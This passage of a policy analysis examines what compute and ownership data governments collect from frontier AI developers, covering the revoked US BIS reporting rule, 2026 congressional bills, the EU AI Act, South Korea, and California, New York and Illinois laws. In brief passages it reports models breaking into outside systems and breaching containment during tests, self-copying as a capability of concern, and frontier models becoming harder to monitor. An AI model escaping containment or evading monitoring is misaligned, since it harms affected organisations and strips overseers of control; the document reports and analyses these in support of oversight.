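Opponents of the order argued that the Defense Production Act did not authorise the government to supervise AI developers. BIS already had the power to conduct industry surveys, and the new rule would have added continuing periodic reports, according to the law firm Skadden (2024). Officials had a decent answer, because the Act allows the government to require reports and record-keeping as well as to conduct studies. Their case for what the reports would cover was weaker. Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary responsible for the rule, described it as a way "to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research" (quoted by the law firm Paul Weiss). Whether a model can copy itself to other computers is different from the usual questions about factories and suppliers. BIS replied that an unreliable or dangerous model could harm the forces that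 depended on it. No court had settled the matter when Trump revoked the order.

The hardware reports had the firmer legal basis, because industrial surveys normally cover how much capacity an industry has and who owns it. A future government that wanted only those figures could probably defend requiring them more easily than it could defend a demand for safety tests.

BIS responded to concerns about the burden by saying that all the companies above its thresholds were well-resourced technology firms, and it certified that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses. This is persuasive about small firms, but the burden estimate of 5,000 hours is less convincing because BIS could ask about matters beyond its listed topics and companies could not know how long the answers would take.

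Companies also had reason to worry about how the government would use their plans. The law firm Winston & Strawn noted that the reports would give officials advance notice of activities whose export to China they might want to restrict. BIS, which would have collected the reports, also administers US export controls.

BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. It promised confidentiality under the Defense Production Act, which also kept the figures from the public. But a ban on disclosure does not prevent theft, and the draft rule had companies notify BIS of unreleased projects by email. The proposal does not describe a secure system, though BIS might have built something safer before the rule took effect.

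### The revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirms. Some accounts instead name Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later. That order required agencies to review the actions they had taken under the already revoked Executive Order 14110.

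Public comment on the BIS proposal closed on 11 October 2024, which left the bureau a little over three months to finish the rule. BIS never issued a final version. A proposed rule is not binding, so companies have no duty to file the quarterly notices, whether or not BIS formally withdrew the proposal.

No total or list of respondents from the January 2024 survey has become public, and it is not publicly known whether BIS kept the answers. Revoking the order did not by itself require the bureau to destroy them. Companies' capacity has grown so fast since then that any figures BIS still has are badly out of date, but they could be a useful baseline for measuring how the companies' shares have changed.

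The revocation also did not change the underlying survey power, so a president could tell BIS to run a new survey as long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force.

### Voluntary commitments in 2026

As of December 2026, no federal law or order specifically requires AI companies to report their training runs or clusters. Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers to voluntarily let the government examine new models for 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. A classified process determines which models count as "covered frontier models", based on their ability to carry out cyber operations. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, the test does not consider compute. The service warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend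 access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the government's approach is not purely voluntary.

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation, based on independent audits and stronger internal controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews. An auditor might well examine a company's compute records while checking its controls, but would have no obvious reason to collect comparable figures from all six.

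### The bills in Congress

By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, keeps the 2023 order's threshold of 10^26 operations and would let the Commerce Department adjust it. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) lists the bill's main duties: large developers would publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report safety incidents, and the very largest would hire licensed outside verifiers. A company could meet all of these duties without disclosing how many chips it controls.

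Two stronger bills followed in the autumn, along with a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, all of which would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

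The announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), mentions safety frameworks, incident reports and transparency, but no register of clusters. Another part of the draft might bring back compute reporting. According to Hashim and colleagues, the regulator could make companies set and keep to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", and compute is the easiest of those inputs to count. To enforce such a limit, the regulator would need a reliable account of a company's total use, probably including the small experiments that rules based on single training runs leave out. That account would give better data on development compute than BIS ever proposed to collect, though it might exclude chips that only serve customers. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after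 18 months.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for legislation along similar lines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. It would also make a developer wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Officials cannot block a training run they don't know about, so such a law would need to require some advance notice, much like the rule BIS drafted in 2024.

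### Overriding state law

With the federal duty gone, the state laws are the only AI-specific reporting rules in the United States, and for most of 2026 it looked as if the federal government might override them. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order to replace differing state rules with a national policy, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Biometric Update reports that the White House argued states should not regulate AI development at all because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

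Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it as written, and asked for narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers. The FRONTIER Act of July narrowed the pre-emption, but a Senate draft in September broadened it again. The Senate draft would override state AI laws and give the federal government power to stop releases, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

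By December the politics had shifted. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws, and Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". Congress is therefore less likely to remove the state reports without replacing them, but a company might have to file under federal and state rules that define the same training run differently. None of these bills has passed, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

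## What the European Union collects about large models

The European Union requires developers to notify the AI Office about a very large model while it is still in training, a standing duty that the United States only drafted. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts such a model on the EU market, so American and Chinese developers have the same duties, whereas BIS's rule would have covered only American persons. But a developer can complete the entire EU procedure without telling the AI Office how many chips it controls.

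### From the training plan to the classification

Suppose a developer plans to train the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on 20,000 H100 chips. The training needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips would finish in about 53 days. The run would pass the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP on the fifteenth day.

The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission, but that period may have started much earlier. The European Commission's *Article 52* starts it when the model meets the threshold or when "it becomes known that it will be met". A developer has to reserve chips long before it uses them. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, which reproduces the Act's explanation of this procedure, concludes that providers (companies that develop a model and market it under their own name) can tell before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold.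 So the developer in the example should probably notify the Commission around the time it approves the plan, perhaps before training starts.

The recital gives two reasons for early notice. Officials can see which powerful models are about to reach the market and start talking to their developers. They can also raise problems before a developer releases a model openly, because after that anyone can keep a copy and safeguards are harder to add.

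Article 52 requires the notification to show only that the model's total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. In practice, that means giving a compute estimate and the reasoning behind it, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines accept a margin of error of about 30%. A developer that proved only that the total exceeded the threshold would comply, but the AI Office could not tell from the notice whether the run used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP or ten times that. BIS's draft notices had the same weakness.

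A model above the threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which makes it a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The developer can argue in the same notification that, exceptionally, the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. For example, a company that had used a great deal of compute on a mediocre model might submit poor test results. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently supported, it rejects them and the classification stands. Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision.

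### Models that nobody notified

A developer might miscount, or might decide that its model is just below the threshold and not report it. If the Commission learns of an unreported systemic-risk model, it can designate the model as one. It can also designate a model that used less than 10^25 FLOP but has equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. *CHAPTER V*, a copy of the provisions from the law firm Hannes Snellman, lists criteria including the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and other users, the kinds of input and output, and the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Training compute is another criterion, and the Commission may infer it from a run's estimated cost, duration or energy use.

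The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel must approve an alert. A provider whose model is designated under Annex XIII must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must then give new reasons.

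It is less clear how officials would find a model that nobody had notified them about. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that build products on someone else's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Officials could also start from outside estimates of training compute. If Kaplan is right that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high, some of those leads would be false, but asking the developer for its own figures would settle the matter.

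The European Commission's AI Office has limited staff. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, and they also have to deal with evaluations, cyberattacks and incidents. In November 2026 several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders about this problem. According to Uuk's summary of the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the signatories argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them, including declarations about compute use. The signatories want stricter enforcement generally, but the text of the Act supports them on this point, since nothing in Article 52 requires an independent check of a compute estimate before the developer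 submits it.

The Commission has also put off some of the detailed rules. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reports that an internal document "de-prioritized" secondary legislation for the year on the criteria for designating systemic-risk models and on a method for estimating energy consumption. The Commission can still designate models, because the Annex XIII criteria already apply, but the delay to the legislation on criteria leaves developers with little idea of how it would weigh one criterion against another. The delay to the energy method affects the quality of the data developers keep.

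### The compute data in the technical documentation

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, whether or not training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents, several of which concern compute: the number of parameters, the computational resources used for training, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption.

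Annex XI does not specify units or formats. The European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, from July 2025, fills much of that gap with a standard documentation form. According to the Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, any provider can use the transparency chapter, which includes the form, to demonstrate that it complies. The table lists what providers using the form record about compute.

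| Information | Legal source | How the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP | Article 52 | Automatically, within two weeks |
| Total training compute, with the method used | Annex XI and the form | On request |
| Training time in calendar days and hardware days | Annex XI (time only) and the form | On request |
| Energy used in training, with the method used | Annex XI and the form | On request |
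| Number of parameters | Annex XI and the form | On request |
| Compute used for inference, on a benchmark | The form | On request |
| Summary of the training content | Article 53 | The provider publishes it |

The only compute information the AI Office receives without asking is the evidence about the threshold. The developer keeps everything more precise in its files until officials ask for it. Companies that build products on the model are entitled to some technical information, but not to these compute and energy figures.

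The entry on hardware days is the most useful for studying concentration. A hardware day is one chip working for one day, and developers report the number of such days for each type of chip. The developer in the example would record 53 calendar days and about 1.06 million H100-days. An official could divide the second figure by the first to recover the 20,000 chips. This is as close as the EU comes to collecting the size of a cluster. The result is an average for one training run, so it excludes any other chips the developer was using at the time. The form also has no entry for who owned the 20,000 chips, so the same figures could describe a company with its own data centre or one that rented the chips only for that run.

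The energy figure could be used to check the others, but only as a rough check, because there is no official method for calculating it. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so the chips in the example would use at most about 18,000 megawatt-hours. If the developer also counted the rest of the servers and the cooling, at a total of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the figure for the same run would be about 36,000 megawatt-hours. Developers must explain their method on the form, so an official could adjust for the difference, but would have to do so separately for each company.

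Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so neither has agreed to use the form. Both must still keep the information in Annex XI, but they can choose how to present it. Coverage of older models is also incomplete, because providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before 2 August 2025.

The public gets only the summary of training content, which is mainly meant to help copyright holders. The summary is hard to use for estimating compute because the usual formula multiplies the number of parameters by the amount of training text. The official template gives the amount of data in broad ranges, and the number of parameters is in the part of the file that stays private. Many developers have published only cursory summaries or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler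 leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

### The public list of systemic-risk models

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk is published, and to keep it up to date. As of December 2026, no official list appears to be public. The Commission's announcement of the start of enforcement links to its guidelines, codes of practice and complaint tools, and says that it has published the names of more than 180 signatories of a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. The announcement doesn't mention a list of models, though the Commission might have published one without announcing it.

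The Act specifies little about the list's contents. It does not require compute figures, and the Commission must respect trade secrets and confidential business information when it publishes the list. The most likely result is a list of models and their providers.

Even a list of names alone would show which companies had trained models of this size, and Epoch AI could compare it with its own count of more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. The two would not match exactly, because the list would omit models whose developers had successfully contested the classification and would include designated models that used less compute.

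Counting entries would be a poor way to measure concentration. A developer with six models of 2 × 10^25 FLOP each would have six entries, while a rival with a single model of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have one, despite using about four times as much training compute in total.

### The information requests of August 2026

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports this date and the letters' title, "Simple request for information", in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, and so saw the process from the companies' side.

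Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, described the requests to Euractiv two days later. The Commission asked some of the developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models against theft by people or by AI, including how they physically protect their infrastructure. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright.

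Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, but the Commission has not confirmed this for the August round. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers got no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the requests went mainly to companies outside those informal talks, and that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. The first round may well have left out the largest American laboratories.

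None of these accounts mentions a question about the size of a training run or the number of chips a company has, though there may have been one. Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties, and that the AI Office now expects every provider to have checked its models against the systemic-risk criteria. That check would normally require an estimate of training compute. But the publicly known questions are about security and copyright, where the Commission had immediate worries.

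Companies' answers to the Commission's requests are not public. A company that ignores a simple request can expect a second one, and the Commission can fine it for ignoring that too. According to Cornelißen, the Commission can also fine a company for a false, incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. This gives companies a far stronger reason to report compute accurately than any voluntary disclosure scheme can, provided that officials can detect a wrong figure.

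A second round of requests followed in October, this time with known recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic. Models from both companies had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests earlier in the year. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that it found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from November, confirms that the two companies received requests and that the panel contributed questions. The Commission asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. According to Uuk's newsletter, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming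 technically harder to monitor.

### Models that never reach the EU market

The October requests raised a legal question that matters for both safety and measuring concentration. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover testing.

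The Commission can reasonably reply that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell other models in the EU, and that officials may need to know how each company contains its experiments to judge whether it manages the risks of those products. The lawyers' reading is also hard to reconcile with Article 52 in every case, since a duty to notify before training ends would mean little if no model counted until its release. The two provisions are compatible if the early notice applies only to models that the developer intends to put on the EU market.

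A model counts as on the market even when customers never see its name, for example when a company builds it into its own product. The recitals make an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could therefore train its largest model, use it only to speed up its own research, and argue that the notification duty never applied. This is close to the situation that worries Hadshar, in which a developer that has automated AI research gets far ahead of its rivals. The EU's records would be least informative about such a developer. They might contain some trace of the model if it wrote training text for a smaller one on sale in Europe, since the EU's totals include synthetic data.

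The same rule does not cover companies that keep their models out of the EU. A Chinese developer serving only Chinese customers has no duty to notify, and neither does an American developer that withholds a model from the EU. As a result, the shares of the companies that do notify would look larger than they are.

### What the AI Office could calculate

If the AI Office requested the documentation for every systemic-risk model, it could work out each company's share of the training compute behind models on the EU market. Suppose three companies' models took 3 × 10^26, 1.5 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Their shares would be 60%, 30% and 10%, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) would be 4,600. No government has published a figure like that for frontier training.

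The calculation could count the compute used to generate synthetic data more than once. If a company uses 10^25 FLOP to generate text and then trains three models on all of it, using another 2 × 10^25 for each, each model's official total is 3 × 10^25. The three totals add up to 9 × 10^25, although the company used only 7 × 10^25. The overlap can't be seen from the totals alone, but the answer to the form's question about method might reveal it.

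Even with that corrected, the result would measure only finished training, not the chips a company uses for experiments and for serving customers. The AI Act does not require anyone to report a cluster. A cloud company with 200,000 chips and no model of its own is not a provider and has no obligations to the AI Office under these rules, though the EU's separate data-centre database may record its electricity use.

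The AI Office could not easily fill this gap by asking broader questions. Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess whether a provider is complying with the Act. It could use this power to demand proof that a model was below 10^25 FLOP, but probably not to demand a full inventory of a company's chips in order to study the market. Article 78's confidentiality rules would also restrict what officials could publish from the answers.

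### South Korea's threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also has a compute threshold but requires different information from companies. Its implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute, ten times the EU's, and adds conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is. A company whose system qualifies must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's lifetime, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. Foreign companies above certain size thresholds must appoint a representative in the country, who can submit the results for them. Because the duty applies only to qualifying systems, the ministry can infer from a submission that the company has a system of this size, but the law does not require an inventory of the company's chips or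 clusters. The 400-billion-parameter model in the example, at about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is well above the EU's threshold but below South Korea's.

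## What California, New York and Illinois collect about frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois use the same threshold as South Korea, 10^26 operations, and like South Korea they mainly require companies above it to report on safety. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. Neither the California nor the New York statute requires a company to disclose, publicly or confidentially, how much compute it used or how many chips it has. New York will, however, keep a register of large developers and collect the names of their owners.

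### The documents a large developer owes

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model on 100,000 chips, using 3 × 10^26 operations, and sells access to it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the company to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, when it brings in outside assessors and how it protects the weights of unreleased models, but none of the topics concerns the amount of hardware.

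When the company releases the model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report must include the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework.

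The company also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. It reports serious incidents to the office within 15 days, giving the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

The company in the example could complete all of this without stating that it used 3 × 10^26 operations or 100,000 chips. A rival that used ten times as many operations on a million chips would have to produce the same kinds of documents.

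New York copied most of California's text almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 2026 amendment that gave the RAISE Act its present form, is slightly stricter in places. Companies must describe their risk management "in detail", and a developer needs the state office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than quarterly. Illinois follows the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so its law probably leaves out compute figures too.

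| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency report on each new frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who receives the internal-use risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
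| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for a violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The internal-use summaries are the most relevant of these documents to concerns about concentrated power, because they cover models that the EU's rules may miss. A developer that kept its best model for its own research would still have to send the state a summary of any risk assessment it made of that use. An attentive official might notice from these summaries that a company had stopped releasing its strongest models. But the summaries do not have to give the model's size or the number of chips running it, and all three states treat these documents mainly as warnings about accidents.

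### Training compute in the published reports

A company can meet the transparency duty within a longer document, such as the system cards that laboratories already publish with new models. A laboratory may publish the same kind of card for a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations as for one trained with 5 × 10^26, and SB 53 does not require the card to state whether the model is legally a frontier model. Counting system cards therefore wouldn't show how many models had passed the threshold.

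Anthropic's experience suggests that the transparency reports have not revealed training compute. SB 53 had been in force for eleven months when Kaplan disclosed that most of the year's Claude models were below the threshold, and outsiders such as Nesov are still guessing which ones are above it. They would not need to guess if the reports gave the figures. Other developers are also free to omit them.

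A company may redact a published document to protect trade secrets or security, but it must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. These requirements apply only to information the company originally included in the document. If it never includes its training compute, it doesn't have to explain the omission under these requirements, which makes the omission harder to notice.

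SB 53 encourages developers to go beyond the listed items and follow the industry's best practices, so a company could volunteer its compute figure. Readers would mostly have to trust it, because the law penalises false statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its own framework, and an inflated or understated compute figure might not count as either.

### New York's disclosure statement

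New York nearly had a law whose coverage depended on the cost of compute. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original version defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model using more than $5 million of compute. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its peak, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the law would have covered some models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

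New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue test. Under the old definition, companies near the limits would have had to keep accounts of their compute spending, which a regulator could have asked to see. The revenue test does not produce a record of that spending.

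The amended act also has a provision with no counterpart in SB 53. Section 1428 (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026) forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in New York without a current disclosure statement. The developer must also have paid its share of the costs of the office that runs the scheme. Because the ban covers development, a company that trains a model in New York has to file before it releases anything.

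The statement must give the developer's identity, every name under which it does business, the addresses of its head office and each New York office, and three people officials can contact. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must also list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer, even if the shares are registered in another name, and everyone who owned that much at any point in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list needs to include only holders of 50% or more.

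The statement could reveal a lot about private laboratories. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in developers that rent their chips, and the statement would name an investor with a 5% stake. An analyst could then connect a company that owns hardware with a company that trains models on it, which is not possible with any compute threshold. The list of former owners would show which investors had left.

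Section 1428 requires developers to name their owners but not to state how much each one holds, so an investor with 6% would look the same as one with 45%. The rule for listed companies is weaker still. A laboratory wholly owned by a listed company would name its parent and probably none of the parent's owners. The section also doesn't define an "interest", which matters where founders hold shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta but owns far less than half of its stock, so Meta's statement need not mention him if an interest means stock.

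A developer must renew its statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of the frontier model changes hands or anything it reported changes materially. A new investor with an 8% stake would presumably count as a material change. More compute would not require an update, since the statement has no entry for it. At the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, a developer's capacity would increase sixteenfold between routine renewals.

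### The portal and the public list

Registration opened on 10 November 2026 through an online portal run by the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. Chip Dispatch expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be among them (*New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). Bot Mutiny reports that the state has not named any developers (*New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026).

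At least part of the register will be public, because Section 1428 requires the office to publish a list of the large developers that have filed statements, without the details of their contact people. It is less clear whether the list will include the developers' owners. The more natural reading seems to be that it will, since explicitly excluding contact details would be pointless if nothing from the statements but names were going to appear. But the section calls for a list of developers, which could mean only their names. The office could settle the matter by publishing the ownership lists from the start.

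Even a list of company names alone would provide new information. A company belongs on the list only if it has trained, or begun to train, at least one model using more than 10^26 operations, so Anthropic's appearance would be fairly good evidence that at least one Claude model had passed the threshold. It would not be conclusive, because a company unsure of its total might register to be safe.

The penalty for failing to register is small. The office can charge a company $1,000 for each day it goes without a statement or leaves false information uncorrected, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. A full year of daily penalties comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. Chip Dispatch mentions fines of $1 million and $3 million, but those come from a separate section of the act, under which the attorney general can sue a large developer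 for failing to "publish or transmit" a required document. A court might decide that a disclosure statement is such a document. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, so someone will be looking for companies that haven't registered.

### How the office charges developers

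The registered developers pay for DIGIT's work on the act. Under section 1428, the Department of Financial Services will assess them "in pro rata shares" to cover the direct and indirect costs of administering the act. The section doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to, and the department does not appear to have published a formula.

The choice could greatly change the bills. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and three companies register. One has revenue of $400 billion, mostly from advertising, and the other two have $50 billion each. The advertising company uses 30% of their combined compute and the others use 35% each.

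| Basis for the shares | Advertising company | Second company | Third company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $3.3 million | $3.3 million | $3.3 million |
| Revenue | $8 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Compute | $3 million | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |

If the department chose compute, it would have to collect a comparable figure from every registered company each time it sent out bills. Anyone who saw the bills could then work out the companies' shares and calculate an HHI, which here would be 3,350. The department is unlikely to choose compute, because revenue is easier to check and the act already uses it to decide who is a large developer. Equal shares would be easier still. Neither method would show who controls the hardware, and an analyst who treated revenue-based bills as a measure of power over AI would badly overrate the advertising company.

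### The Illinois audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, which began as SB 315, goes further than the other two laws in checking what companies claim. It requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This requirement starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from relying on developers' own documents to having someone else verify them.

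The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists audit requirements on access, record-keeping, and reporting and publishing the results. Because the audit is about compliance, the auditor mostly needs to compare a company's published framework with what its staff did. For example, if the framework promises a test for help with biological weapons before each release, the auditor would check whether the company ran it.

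A careful auditor would also have a reason to examine training compute. Suppose a company lists one frontier model, trained with 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and treats a second as exempt because it recorded only 9 × 10^25. If that second total left out 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the model was above the threshold and the company owed a transparency report on it. To catch the mistake, the auditor would have to check the training records of models near the threshold instead of accepting the company's list, and would then have better compute figures than any state agency has.

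The public would probably see little of this. To establish compliance, the auditor need only report that the company classified its models correctly, and could leave out the totals. Each company also hires its own auditor, so unless Illinois prescribes a common method, the auditors' figures would be no easier to add together than the companies' own.

The other two states have weaker ways of discovering that a company has misjudged its position. California's SB 53 protects employees who report violations to the attorney general, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who schedules training runs would know the total compute but may not be covered, and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

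### Companies missing from the roster

From 2027, anyone monitoring concentration will have New York's list of frontier developers, some ownership data and a growing number of safety documents. The list will omit companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models, because they are not frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Oracle, one of the largest owners of AI compute, will therefore not appear unless it trains a model above the threshold itself, however many chips it rents to companies that do.

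The RAISE Act also leaves out some developers. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a Chinese laboratory with no business there has no duty to register. The act exempts Empire AI, a consortium that runs shared computing for researchers in New York, and the state's accredited universities when they do academic research. Public institutions hold far less AI hardware than companies do, so these exemptions have little effect on the evidence on concentration today. They would matter more to anyone tracking whether public computing was catching up.

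Without amounts, you can tell almost nothing from the number of names about how unequal the companies are. Tracking the number over several years would still be useful, since a drop from eight names to four would be a warning. However, a merger, a fall in revenue or a switch to smaller training runs could each remove a name, and only the merger would clearly have made the field more concentrated.

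Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This could help states respond to incidents, but it would not supply the missing figures for companies' total compute, because the reports would not have to include them.

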